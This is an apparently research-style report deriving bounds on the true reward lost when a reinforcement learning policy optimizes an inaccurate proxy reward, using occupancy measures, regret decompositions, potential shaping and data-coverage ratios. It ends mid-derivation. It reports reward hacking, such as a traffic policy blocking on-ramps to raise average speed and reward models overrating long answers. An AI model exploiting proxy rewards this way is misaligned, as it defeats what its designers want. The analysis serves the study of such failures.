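# How much true reward is lost by optimizing an inaccurate reward function: bounds from occupancy measures

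## Policies, occupancy measures and regret

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, a number it receives after each action. The result of training is a policy, which is a rule for picking actions. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a policy, so they usually train it on a stand-in. The true reward is the function the designer wants maximized, and the proxy reward is the function that training maximizes, such as a handwritten formula or a model fitted to human judgments. This report covers how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy, and what the difference between the two functions can guarantee about that loss. A small average difference alone guarantees very little about it.

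A proxy reward usually seems adequate until a policy is optimized for it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. While the cars drive roughly as people do, the two rewards are correlated, since faster traffic means shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps stand still and their commutes become arbitrarily long. This policy scored about −57,380 on the true reward, compared with about −2,280 for a policy modeled on human driving.

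The designer's check was reasonable for ordinary driving, where people hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp and higher speeds therefore almost always went with shorter commutes. To turn this observation into a bound, we need an exact description of which states a policy visits and how often. The standard description is the occupancy measure.

### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. Its dynamics give the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite here, so the formulas use sums rather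 than integrals.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A reward received at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A reward of 1 per step therefore has a discounted total of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This number, the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps matter. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100.

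Two value functions break the return down by starting point. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from starting in $s$, taking action $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and following $\pi$ after that. Each determines the other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

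The return of the whole policy is the average of $V^\pi$ over starting states.

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. From a single start state, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ leads to state B. Both A and B are absorbing, which means that the process never leaves them, so the only choice is the first one. The true reward $R$ is 0 in the start state, 0.5 per step in A and 0 per step in B. The proxy $\hat R$ differs only in B, where it is 1 per step. State A can represent ordinary driving, and B the blocked on-ramp.

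With $\gamma=0.99$, staying in A forever is worth $0.5\times 100=50$ under the true reward. The policy $\pi_A$, which chooses $a$, reaches A after one step, so its return is $0.99\times 50=49.5$. The policy $\pi_B$, which chooses $b$, has a return of 0. The proxy also gives $\pi_A$ a return of 49.5 but gives $\pi_B$ a return of 99, so a perfect optimizer of the proxy goes to B.

### Where a policy spends its time

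The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}w_t\,\Pr(\text{step }t\text{ of a run under }\pi\text{ is }(s,a)),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1, so $d^\pi$ is a probability distribution. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) note in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ form a geometric distribution over time steps. So if the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair of the run.

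In the example, the run ends right after the first step with probability 0.01, so both policies have occupancy 0.01 at the start. The remaining 0.99 is in A for $\pi_A$ and in B for $\pi_B$, so their occupancy measures overlap only at the start.

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. No policy can spend half its time at the start state of the example, because every action leaves it. The feasible distributions are the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations, one per state, called the Bellman flow equations:

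$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in $s$. On the right, the first term is the contribution from runs that begin in $s$, and the second is the flow into $s$ from other state-action pairs or from $s$ itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equation as a conservation law, under which the discounted rate of entering a state equals the rate of leaving it.

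We derive the equation by splitting the sum that defines $d^\pi$ into its first term and the rest. The first term gives $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$. In every later term, the process reached $s$ from some state-action pair one step earlier, so the rest of the sum is the same series shifted by one step and multiplied by $\gamma$. For state A under $\pi_A$, the equation becomes $0.99=0+0.99\times(0.01+0.99)$, which is correct.

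Conversely, any nonnegative $d$ that solves the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. One such policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$, with an arbitrary choice in states that $d$ never visits. With this policy fixed, the flow equations become a linear system for the state shares alone, which has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. The state shares of $d$ and $d^\pi$ both solve this system, so $d=d^\pi$. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on this correspondence to treat the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the solution of the decision problem. The feasible set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its geometry matters when measuring distances between rewards.

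All this effort pays off in one identity. Move the expectation inside the sum that defines the return, and collect the terms that belong to the same state-action pair:

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,R(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\frac{\langle d^\pi,R\rangle}{1-\gamma}.$$

The return is the effective horizon times the average reward under the occupancy measure. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) states the identity in this form. For $\pi_A$, the return is $100\times 0.99\times 0.5=49.5$, as before.

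So the return is linear in $d^\pi$ but not in the policy. If reaching some state takes the same unlikely choice in three successive states, each with probability $p$, then the occupancy of that state and the reward it contributes are both proportional to $p^3$. Working with occupancies confines this nonlinearity to the map from $\pi$ to $d^\pi$. The occupancy measure also leaves out the order of events in time. If two policies have the same occupancy measure, they have the same return under every reward function of this kind.

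Authors differ on where to put the factor $1-\gamma$, which can easily cause confusion. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out of the occupancy measure, so the return is $\eta^\pi\cdot R$ with $\eta^\pi=d^\pi/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, $\eta^{\pi_A}$ would be 1 at the start and 99 in A. Laidlaw and colleagues include the factor in both the occupancy measure and the return, so their return is an average reward per step, and $\pi_A$ earns 0.495. On this scale, a bound can appear not to depend on the horizon only because every term has already been multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

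### Regret and reward error

The regret of a policy is the best achievable true return minus its own true return:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi).$$

Regret is zero for a policy that is optimal under the true reward and positive for every other policy. The regret of $\pi_B$ is $49.5-0=49.5$, which is all the true reward available.

Much of the literature, including *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), uses "regret" for the loss that an algorithm accumulates from poor actions while it is still learning, which grows with the length of training. In this report, regret is a property of one finished policy. Many authors call this suboptimality. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses that term, but its version also subtracts a penalty on the policy from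 each return.

Now for the difference between the two rewards. The reward error is $e(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)$, positive where the proxy overrates a pair. Since the return is linear in the reward as well as in the occupancy,

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_R(\pi)=\frac{\langle d^\pi,e\rangle}{1-\gamma}.$$

The difference between a policy's proxy return and its true return is the average reward error under *that policy's own* occupancy measure, times the effective horizon. Errors in places the policy never visits contribute nothing. The difference is 0 for $\pi_A$ and $100\times 0.99\times 1=99$ for $\pi_B$.

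| | True reward | Proxy reward | Error $e$ | Occupancy of $\pi_A$ | Occupancy of $\pi_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| State A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| State B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

There are two common ways to summarize $e$ as a single number. The worst-case error, $\|e\|_\infty=\max_{s,a}|e(s,a)|$, is the largest gap over all state-action pairs. The average error, $\mathbb{E}_\mu|e|=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|$, weights the gaps by a training distribution $\mu$, the distribution of state-action pairs on which the error was measured or minimized. The absolute value stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates. The average cannot exceed the maximum, but it can be far smaller. If the training data in the example come from $\pi_A$, the average error is 0 while the worst-case error is 1. If one step in a thousand in the training data is in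 B, the average is still only 0.001.

Neither number is satisfactory. The worst-case error holds for every policy, but computing it requires knowing the true reward at every pair, including pairs nobody has observed. It may also be very large. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions that assume $|R-\hat R|\le c$ at every pair because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking (a high proxy score with poor true performance), the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The average error can be estimated from a sample, but it doesn't limit the error at pairs where $\mu$ is zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) encounter this problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* when they look for the most damaging true reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's data. Their constraints don't restrict the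 reward at pairs the reference policy never visits, so the damaging reward can be arbitrarily bad there. Any useful bound built on the average error therefore has to include some measure of how well $\mu$ covers the pairs the optimized policy visits.

### Checked on some data, then optimized

This gap now gets the most attention in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Many treatments reduce the decision process to one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The effective horizon is then 1, and the occupancy of a prompt-response pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that response. Even in this one-step case, the optimized model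 produces a different distribution of responses from the one used for the comparisons.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that good average accuracy in the reward model is not enough. The model must also be reliable on the responses that optimization favors, so they consider how much true utility is lost at the response that maximizes the learned reward. That response may score highly because the model overrates it. (They define the error as true minus learned, the reverse of $e$, so an overrated response has a negative error in their notation. Their text calls the dangerous errors positive, which looks like a slip.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that may learn that length predicts preference. This can be quite accurate for the answers in the data, but that is little evidence that it holds for the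 much longer answers a policy might start to write.

A change of distribution need not ruin the reward, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training runs in which a judge model's estimated probability that an answer is correct served as the reward for a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Every run logged the actual correctness of all 25,600 sampled answers, so the reward could be checked on the changing policy's own output, which the judge had not seen during calibration. The expected calibration error, roughly the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. The runs could measure $e$ under $d^\pi$ directly because the questions had an answer key, but no such log exists when the true reward is a person's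 considered preference.

Training may also end before the policy reaches the places where the proxy is wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a result about policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities in small steps toward higher reward. For the common softmax policies, an output contributes to each step in proportion to its own probability. Training on the proxy therefore yields nearly the same policy as training on the true reward if the proxy errs only on outputs that are very improbable under the initial policy. In the example, a policy that starts out choosing $b$ one time in a million gets almost no push toward B for a long while, even though B gives twice the reward of A. Regret bounds for the proxy's optimal policy do not account for this, because they apply to the policy that maximizes $\hat R$, however unlikely its behavior was when training began.

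## The basic bound: from reward error to regret

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy trained on the proxy, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy under the true reward $R$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)$. Both returns depend on $R$, which the designer doesn't have, so we first rewrite each one as a proxy return plus a correction for the reward error.

### Splitting the regret into three terms

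As before, $J_R(\pi)=J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\langle d^\pi,e\rangle/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. Apply this to $\pi^*$ and to $\hat\pi$, then subtract:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\Big[J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)-\frac{\langle d^{\pi^*},e\rangle}{1-\gamma}\Big]-\Big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-\frac{\langle d^{\hat\pi},e\rangle}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

Regrouping gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\langle d^{\hat\pi},e\rangle}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\langle d^{\pi^*},e\rangle}{1-\gamma}-\big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big].$$

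This is an exact identity. The first term is how much the proxy overestimates the trained policy's true reward. The second, including its minus sign, is how much the proxy underestimates the optimal policy's true reward. The bracket is the proxy margin, which is how much more proxy reward the trained policy earns than $\pi^*$.

Moving the bracket to the other side shows that the first two terms together equal regret plus margin, so for a fixed total, a larger margin means a smaller regret. If a policy has a lower true return than $\pi^*$ but scores higher on the proxy, the reward error must make up the difference in true return, and only the excess appears as a margin. In the example with states A and B, $\hat\pi$ is $\pi_B$ and $\pi^*$ is $\pi_A$. The first two terms total 99, all of it from the error in B. The margin is $99-49.5=49.5$, and the regret is the remaining 49.5.

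Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove the same decomposition for language models in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Their process has one step, and their objective also subtracts a penalty, $\eta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the trained model and the starting model. The decomposition holds for any learned reward, and the proof is a few lines of algebra. If the trained policy exactly maximizes the penalized proxy, the last term, including the penalties, equals $-\eta$ times the divergence of the comparison policy from the trained one, so it cannot increase the regret.

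The first term is the hardest to control. If a policy were fixed before anyone collected the data, overestimates and underestimates might average out. But $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat R$, so it tends to end up where chance in the data made $\hat R$ too high. Xiong and colleagues point out that the error and the distribution it is averaged over both depend on the same dataset. They subtract an uncertainty estimate from the learned reward, large enough that with high probability the result nowhere exceeds the true reward. Then $e\le 0$ everywhere, the first term cannot be positive, and only errors on the comparison policy's behavior can contribute to regret.

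### The worst-case bound

Suppose that training gets within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ of the best possible proxy return. The best proxy return is at least $J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)$, since $\pi^*$ is one of the policies available, so

$$J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\ \ge\ -\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

Putting this into the decomposition removes the margin, which depends on the unknown $\pi^*$:

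$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\langle d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*},\,e\rangle}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The inner product is a sum of occupancy differences times errors. Replacing every error by the largest one in absolute value can only increase the total, which gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\|d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*}\|_1\,\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

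Here $\|d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. It is 0 if the policies visit every state-action pair equally often and 2 if they have no state-action pair in common. The last step replaces it by 2, so the bound can be computed without knowing either policy. This makes the bound much looser when the trained policy behaves much like the optimal one.

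The constant appears as early as 1994, in Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. They showed that a policy that looks one step ahead, using estimates of the optimal values that are all within $\epsilon$ of the truth, loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the immediate rewards are also off by up to $\alpha$, the bound grows by $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. They interpreted this as a loss per step of about twice the approximation error.

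Their policy differs from $\hat\pi$, which also plans with the wrong reward at every future step. One could still fit $\hat\pi$ into their framework by treating the proxy's optimal values as estimates of the true ones. Those estimates can be off by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the corollary would give a bound of $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Comparing whole returns through occupancy measures avoids the extra horizon factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

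The step that brings in the occupancy distance is also useful when the reward is held fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from demonstrated behavior, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study the case where every demonstrator is imperfect. If a demonstrator with occupancy $d$ is at most $\epsilon$ short of optimal under a candidate reward with values between 0 and 1, then an ideal expert with occupancy $d_e$ is at most $\|d-d_e\|_1+\epsilon$ short of optimal under the same reward. No horizon factor appears because they measure suboptimality per step. The two terms, a distance between occupancies and an allowance for imperfect optimization, correspond to those above.

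### Errors that cancel

The inner-product form depends on the difference between two occupancy measures, so errors that contribute equally to both cancel. A bound that uses only the maximum error does not account for this cancellation.

The simplest such error is a constant. If the proxy overrates every state-action pair by $c$, each occupancy measure sums to 1, so each inner product rises by $c$ and the difference is unchanged. We can therefore subtract any constant from $e$ before taking the maximum. The best choice is the midpoint between the largest and smallest error, and it leaves

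$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\max e-\min e}{1-\gamma}\cdot\tfrac12\|d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*}\|_1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The bound on regret depends on how much the proxy's error varies, not on how large it is. If a proxy is too high by 1,000 everywhere, optimizing it loses no true reward.

Potential shaping is a much larger family of harmless errors. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it as a way to give a learning program hints without changing what it should learn. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This depends on the next state, whereas $e$ depends only on the current state and action. With the dynamics fixed, averaging over the next state makes no difference to any policy's return, so we can use

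$$F(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The inner product of $F$ with an occupancy measure $d$ is

$$\langle d,F\rangle=\sum_{s'}\Phi(s')\Big[\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\Big]-\sum_{s}\Phi(s)\sum_a d(s,a).$$

The expression in square brackets is the discounted flow into $s'$. By the Bellman flow equation it equals $\sum_a d(s',a)-(1-\gamma)\rho(s')$. After this substitution the two sums over $d$ cancel, and

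$$\langle d,F\rangle=-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)\Phi(s).$$

The right side depends only on the starting distribution and the potential, so it is the same for every policy, and $\langle d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*},F\rangle=0$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ shows that shaping lowers every policy's return by the average potential of the start state, the form in which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the result. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is the special case where $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

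The potentials also cancel along a single run. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it, until only the initial $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual transitions around a cycle can still carry positive shaping rewards. But the discounted total over the whole run is the same for every policy, so no policy gains an advantage by cycling.

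The example shows how large a harmless error can be. If $\Phi=-100$ in B and 0 elsewhere, every step in B gets an extra reward of $-99+100=1$, which is the original proxy's error. But choosing $b$ in the start state also gets a penalty of 99. A proxy with both errors has a maximum error of 99, so the worst-case bound is 19,800. Its regret is zero, because the entry penalty exactly offsets the later rewards, $\pi_B$ has a proxy return of 0, and a perfect optimizer goes to A. The original proxy is harmful because it rewards staying in B without penalizing entry.

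The difference between any two feasible occupancy measures is perpendicular to every shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the shaping terms as a linear space with one dimension per state. With 100 states and 10 actions, the error is a vector of 1,000 numbers, and its component in the 100-dimensional space of shaping terms has no effect on regret. So before computing the bound, we can subtract the shaping term that minimizes the largest error. In the example, potentials of −49.5 in the start state and in A and −50.5 in B reduce the largest error from 1 to 0.495. This lowers the bound from 200 to 99. No potential can lower it further, because 99 equals the inner-product term.

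All this requires $F$ to use the same dynamics and discount factor as the flow equations. Averaging the shaping over next states to make it a function of $s$ and $a$ ties it to the transition probabilities used in the average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any such averaging gives an equivalent reward only for one transition function. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes of this kind guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

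### How tight the bound is

The bound $2\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ cannot be improved if the maximum error is all we know. Suppose a single state has two actions with true rewards $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, and the proxy gives them rewards 0 and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is positive but tiny. The maximum error is then $\epsilon + \delta$. The optimizer picks the second action forever, so the regret is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which approaches the bound as $\delta$ goes to 0. Regret gets this close to the bound only when the proxy underestimates the best behavior about as much as it overestimates the chosen one, and scores the two almost equally.

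In the A/B example, we can vary the proxy's reward in B, $x$, and keep everything else fixed. The rows below assume perfect optimization of the proxy.

| Proxy reward $x$ in B | Policy chosen | Inner-product term | Proxy margin | True regret | $2\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | $\pi_A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| 0.51 | $\pi_B$ | 50.49 | 0.99 | 49.5 | 102 |
| 1 | $\pi_B$ | 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 200 |
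| 10 | $\pi_B$ | 990 | 940.5 | 49.5 | 2,000 |

For any $x$ above 0.5, the inner-product term is $99x$ and the margin is $99x-49.5$. As $x$ falls towards 0.5, the margin approaches zero and the inner-product bound approaches the true regret of 49.5. The cruder bound in the last column only falls to 100, because all of the error is in B. Subtracting a constant 0.25 from the proxy changes the errors to −0.25 in A and at the start and +0.25 in B, which lowers the bound to 50. The remaining excess of 0.5 comes from the start state, which both policies visit. Since the error doesn't depend on the action, we can compare the policies by the time they spend in each state, where the distance is 1.98 rather than 2. This lowers the bound to exactly 49.5.

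The true reward lies between 0 and 0.5, however, so no policy's regret can exceed 50, whatever the proxy. Every figure in the last column exceeds 50, so that column is useless here. In general, the bound adds information only if the error varies less than the true reward does. The bound can also be tight in such cases. If we raise the true reward in B to 0.4 and set the proxy there just above 0.5, the error is about 0.1, the regret is $49.5-39.6=9.9$, and the inner-product bound approaches the same 9.9, far below 50.

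### Wrong rewards and failed training

The reward error and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ are different kinds of failure, and we can't distinguish them from a policy's true return alone. Suppose training in the example produces a policy that chooses $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. Its true return and its regret are both 24.75. If the proxy equals the true reward, then $e=0$ and the entire regret is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$, so more training would help. If the proxy instead gives a reward of 1 per step in B, the same policy has a proxy return of 74.25 out of a possible 99. Then $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is again 24.75, but more training would double the regret.

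The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) objects that a good reward can fail this test because the learning algorithm failed. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem and adds that the test takes a lot of computation.

The bound adds the two failures as separate terms, so poor optimization raises the bound even when it protects the designer from the proxy. For the half-and-half policy with the faulty proxy, the inner-product term is 49.5, and adding $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ gives a bound of 74.25, three times the actual regret. The exact decomposition gives the actual regret because it keeps the margin, which is positive here, whereas the bound uses the worst margin compatible with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

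### A ceiling, not a forecast

The first two rows of the table differ by 0.02 in one proxy reward. The bound in the last column rises from 98 to 102, while the regret jumps from 0 to 49.5. An optimizer that always takes the higher-scoring option can switch completely when another option scores slightly higher, and no smooth function of the error can reproduce that jump. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, smooths the switch and leads to a bound that is quadratic in the error. In the last two rows of the table, the error rises tenfold but the regret stays the same.

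A large error need not cause any regret. If the proxy is exactly twice the true reward, then $e=R$, which may be large, but both rewards have the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is random regardless of the action. If rewards depend only on the states visited, every policy in this environment earns the same return, so regret is zero for every pair of rewards. They therefore conclude that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments.

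A small error guarantees a small regret, but only in absolute terms. Skalse and colleagues note that $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ become arbitrarily close as $\epsilon$ shrinks, yet rank all policies in opposite order. This is consistent with the bound because, if the true reward is $\epsilon R$, there is very little true return to lose, and even a policy that loses all of it has a small regret.

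Discounting can have the same effect even in an important task. Singh and Yee warn about this for tasks whose only objective is to reach a goal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, the best policy has a return of about 0.005, and a policy that never arrives has a return of 0. A regret bound of that size would allow complete failure. Before relying on a bound, the designer therefore has to compare it with the difference in true return between success and failure.

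## Average error and the coverage of the training data

Designers rarely know the maximum error of a reward model. They fit the model by regression or a similar procedure, which minimizes its average error on the training data. Munos (2003) objected in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that the performance bounds then available for reinforcement learning depended on the maximum error, while most function approximators minimized a weighted squared error. *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* calls it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require a good approximation over the whole state space.

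A bound on the average error always gives a bound on the largest error. If the average weights $N$ states equally, the largest absolute error is at most $N$ times the average absolute error, since a single state could account for all of the error. But with a million states, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1,000 in one of them. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, calls bounds obtained this way very loose for large problems. Comparing the state-action pairs in the training data with those that a policy visits works better.

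### Changing the distribution

Start from the inner-product bound, $\langle d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*},e\rangle/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$. Taking absolute values inside each of the two averages gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}|e|+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}|e|}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

Both averages use a policy's occupancy measure, but the designer measured the error under the training distribution $\mu$. To get from one to the other, multiply and divide by $\mu$:

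$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|e|=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,|e(s,a)|\ \le\ C(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|e|,\qquad C(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The coverage ratio $C(\pi)$ is the largest value, over all pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. If a policy visits no pair more than five times as often as it occurs in the data, the policy's average error is at most five times the average error on the data. The ratio is 1 when the two distributions are equal and larger otherwise. It is infinite if the policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data. In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from a fixed dataset, the ratio is usually called the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) defines it with the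 same discounted occupancy measures used here.

Applying the inequality to both policies gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\big[C(\hat\pi)+C(\pi^*)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu|e|}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

In the worst-case bound, the sum of the two coverage ratios replaces the 2, and the average error replaces the maximum error.

### A thousandth of the data in B

In the A/B example, suppose 0.01 of the training data comes from the start state, 0.989 from A and 0.001 from B. These fractions are the occupancy measure of a policy that chooses $b$ in one run out of 990. The proxy is too high by 1 in B and correct elsewhere, so the average error is 0.001.

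The policy $\pi_B$ spends 0.99 of its time in B, which is 990 times the data's share. The first step has the same ratio, since $\pi_B$ always chooses $b$ and the data do so once in 990 runs. So $C(\pi_B)=990$. For $\pi_A$ the ratio is $0.99/0.989$, or about 1.001. A perfect optimizer of the proxy chooses $\pi_B$, and the bound on its regret is

$$100\times(990+1.001)\times 0.001\approx 99.1.$$

The true regret is 49.5. Changing the distribution adds almost nothing to the gap between the bound and the true regret here, because $990\times 0.001=0.99$ is exactly the average error under $\pi_B$'s occupancy measure. Nearly all of the gap comes from the proxy margin of 49.5, which the bound leaves out.

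Now make B rarer in the data, move the difference to A, and leave the proxy alone.

| Share of data in B | Average error | $C(\pi_B)$ | Bound | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 110.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 990 | 99.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 990,000 | 99.0 | 49.5 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | none | 49.5 |

The average error falls by a factor of 100,000 between the first row and the fourth, but the coverage ratio rises by the same factor and the regret stays the same. In the last row, the proxy fits the data perfectly, and optimizing it still loses all the true reward. So a limit on the average error, however strict, guarantees nothing about regret by itself.

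Every bound in the table is larger than 49.5, the most that any policy can lose here, so none of them is informative. If the data came equally from $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, both ratios would be 2, and the bound would fall below 49.5 for any average error under about 0.124. With only a thousandth of the data in B, a designer who doesn't yet know which policy training will produce has to allow for a ratio of 990, so the average error must be below about 0.0005 for the bound to be informative. If all of the error is in B, this limit corresponds to an error of about 0.5 there, the point at which B's proxy reward starts to exceed A's.

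### The squared-error version

Least-squares regression controls the mean squared error rather than the mean absolute error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, gives a matching bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}|e|\Big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^\pi\|\mu)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

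Here $\chi^2(d\|\mu)=\sum(d-\mu)^2/\mu$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal. The last equality follows from expanding the square. Applying this to both policies yields

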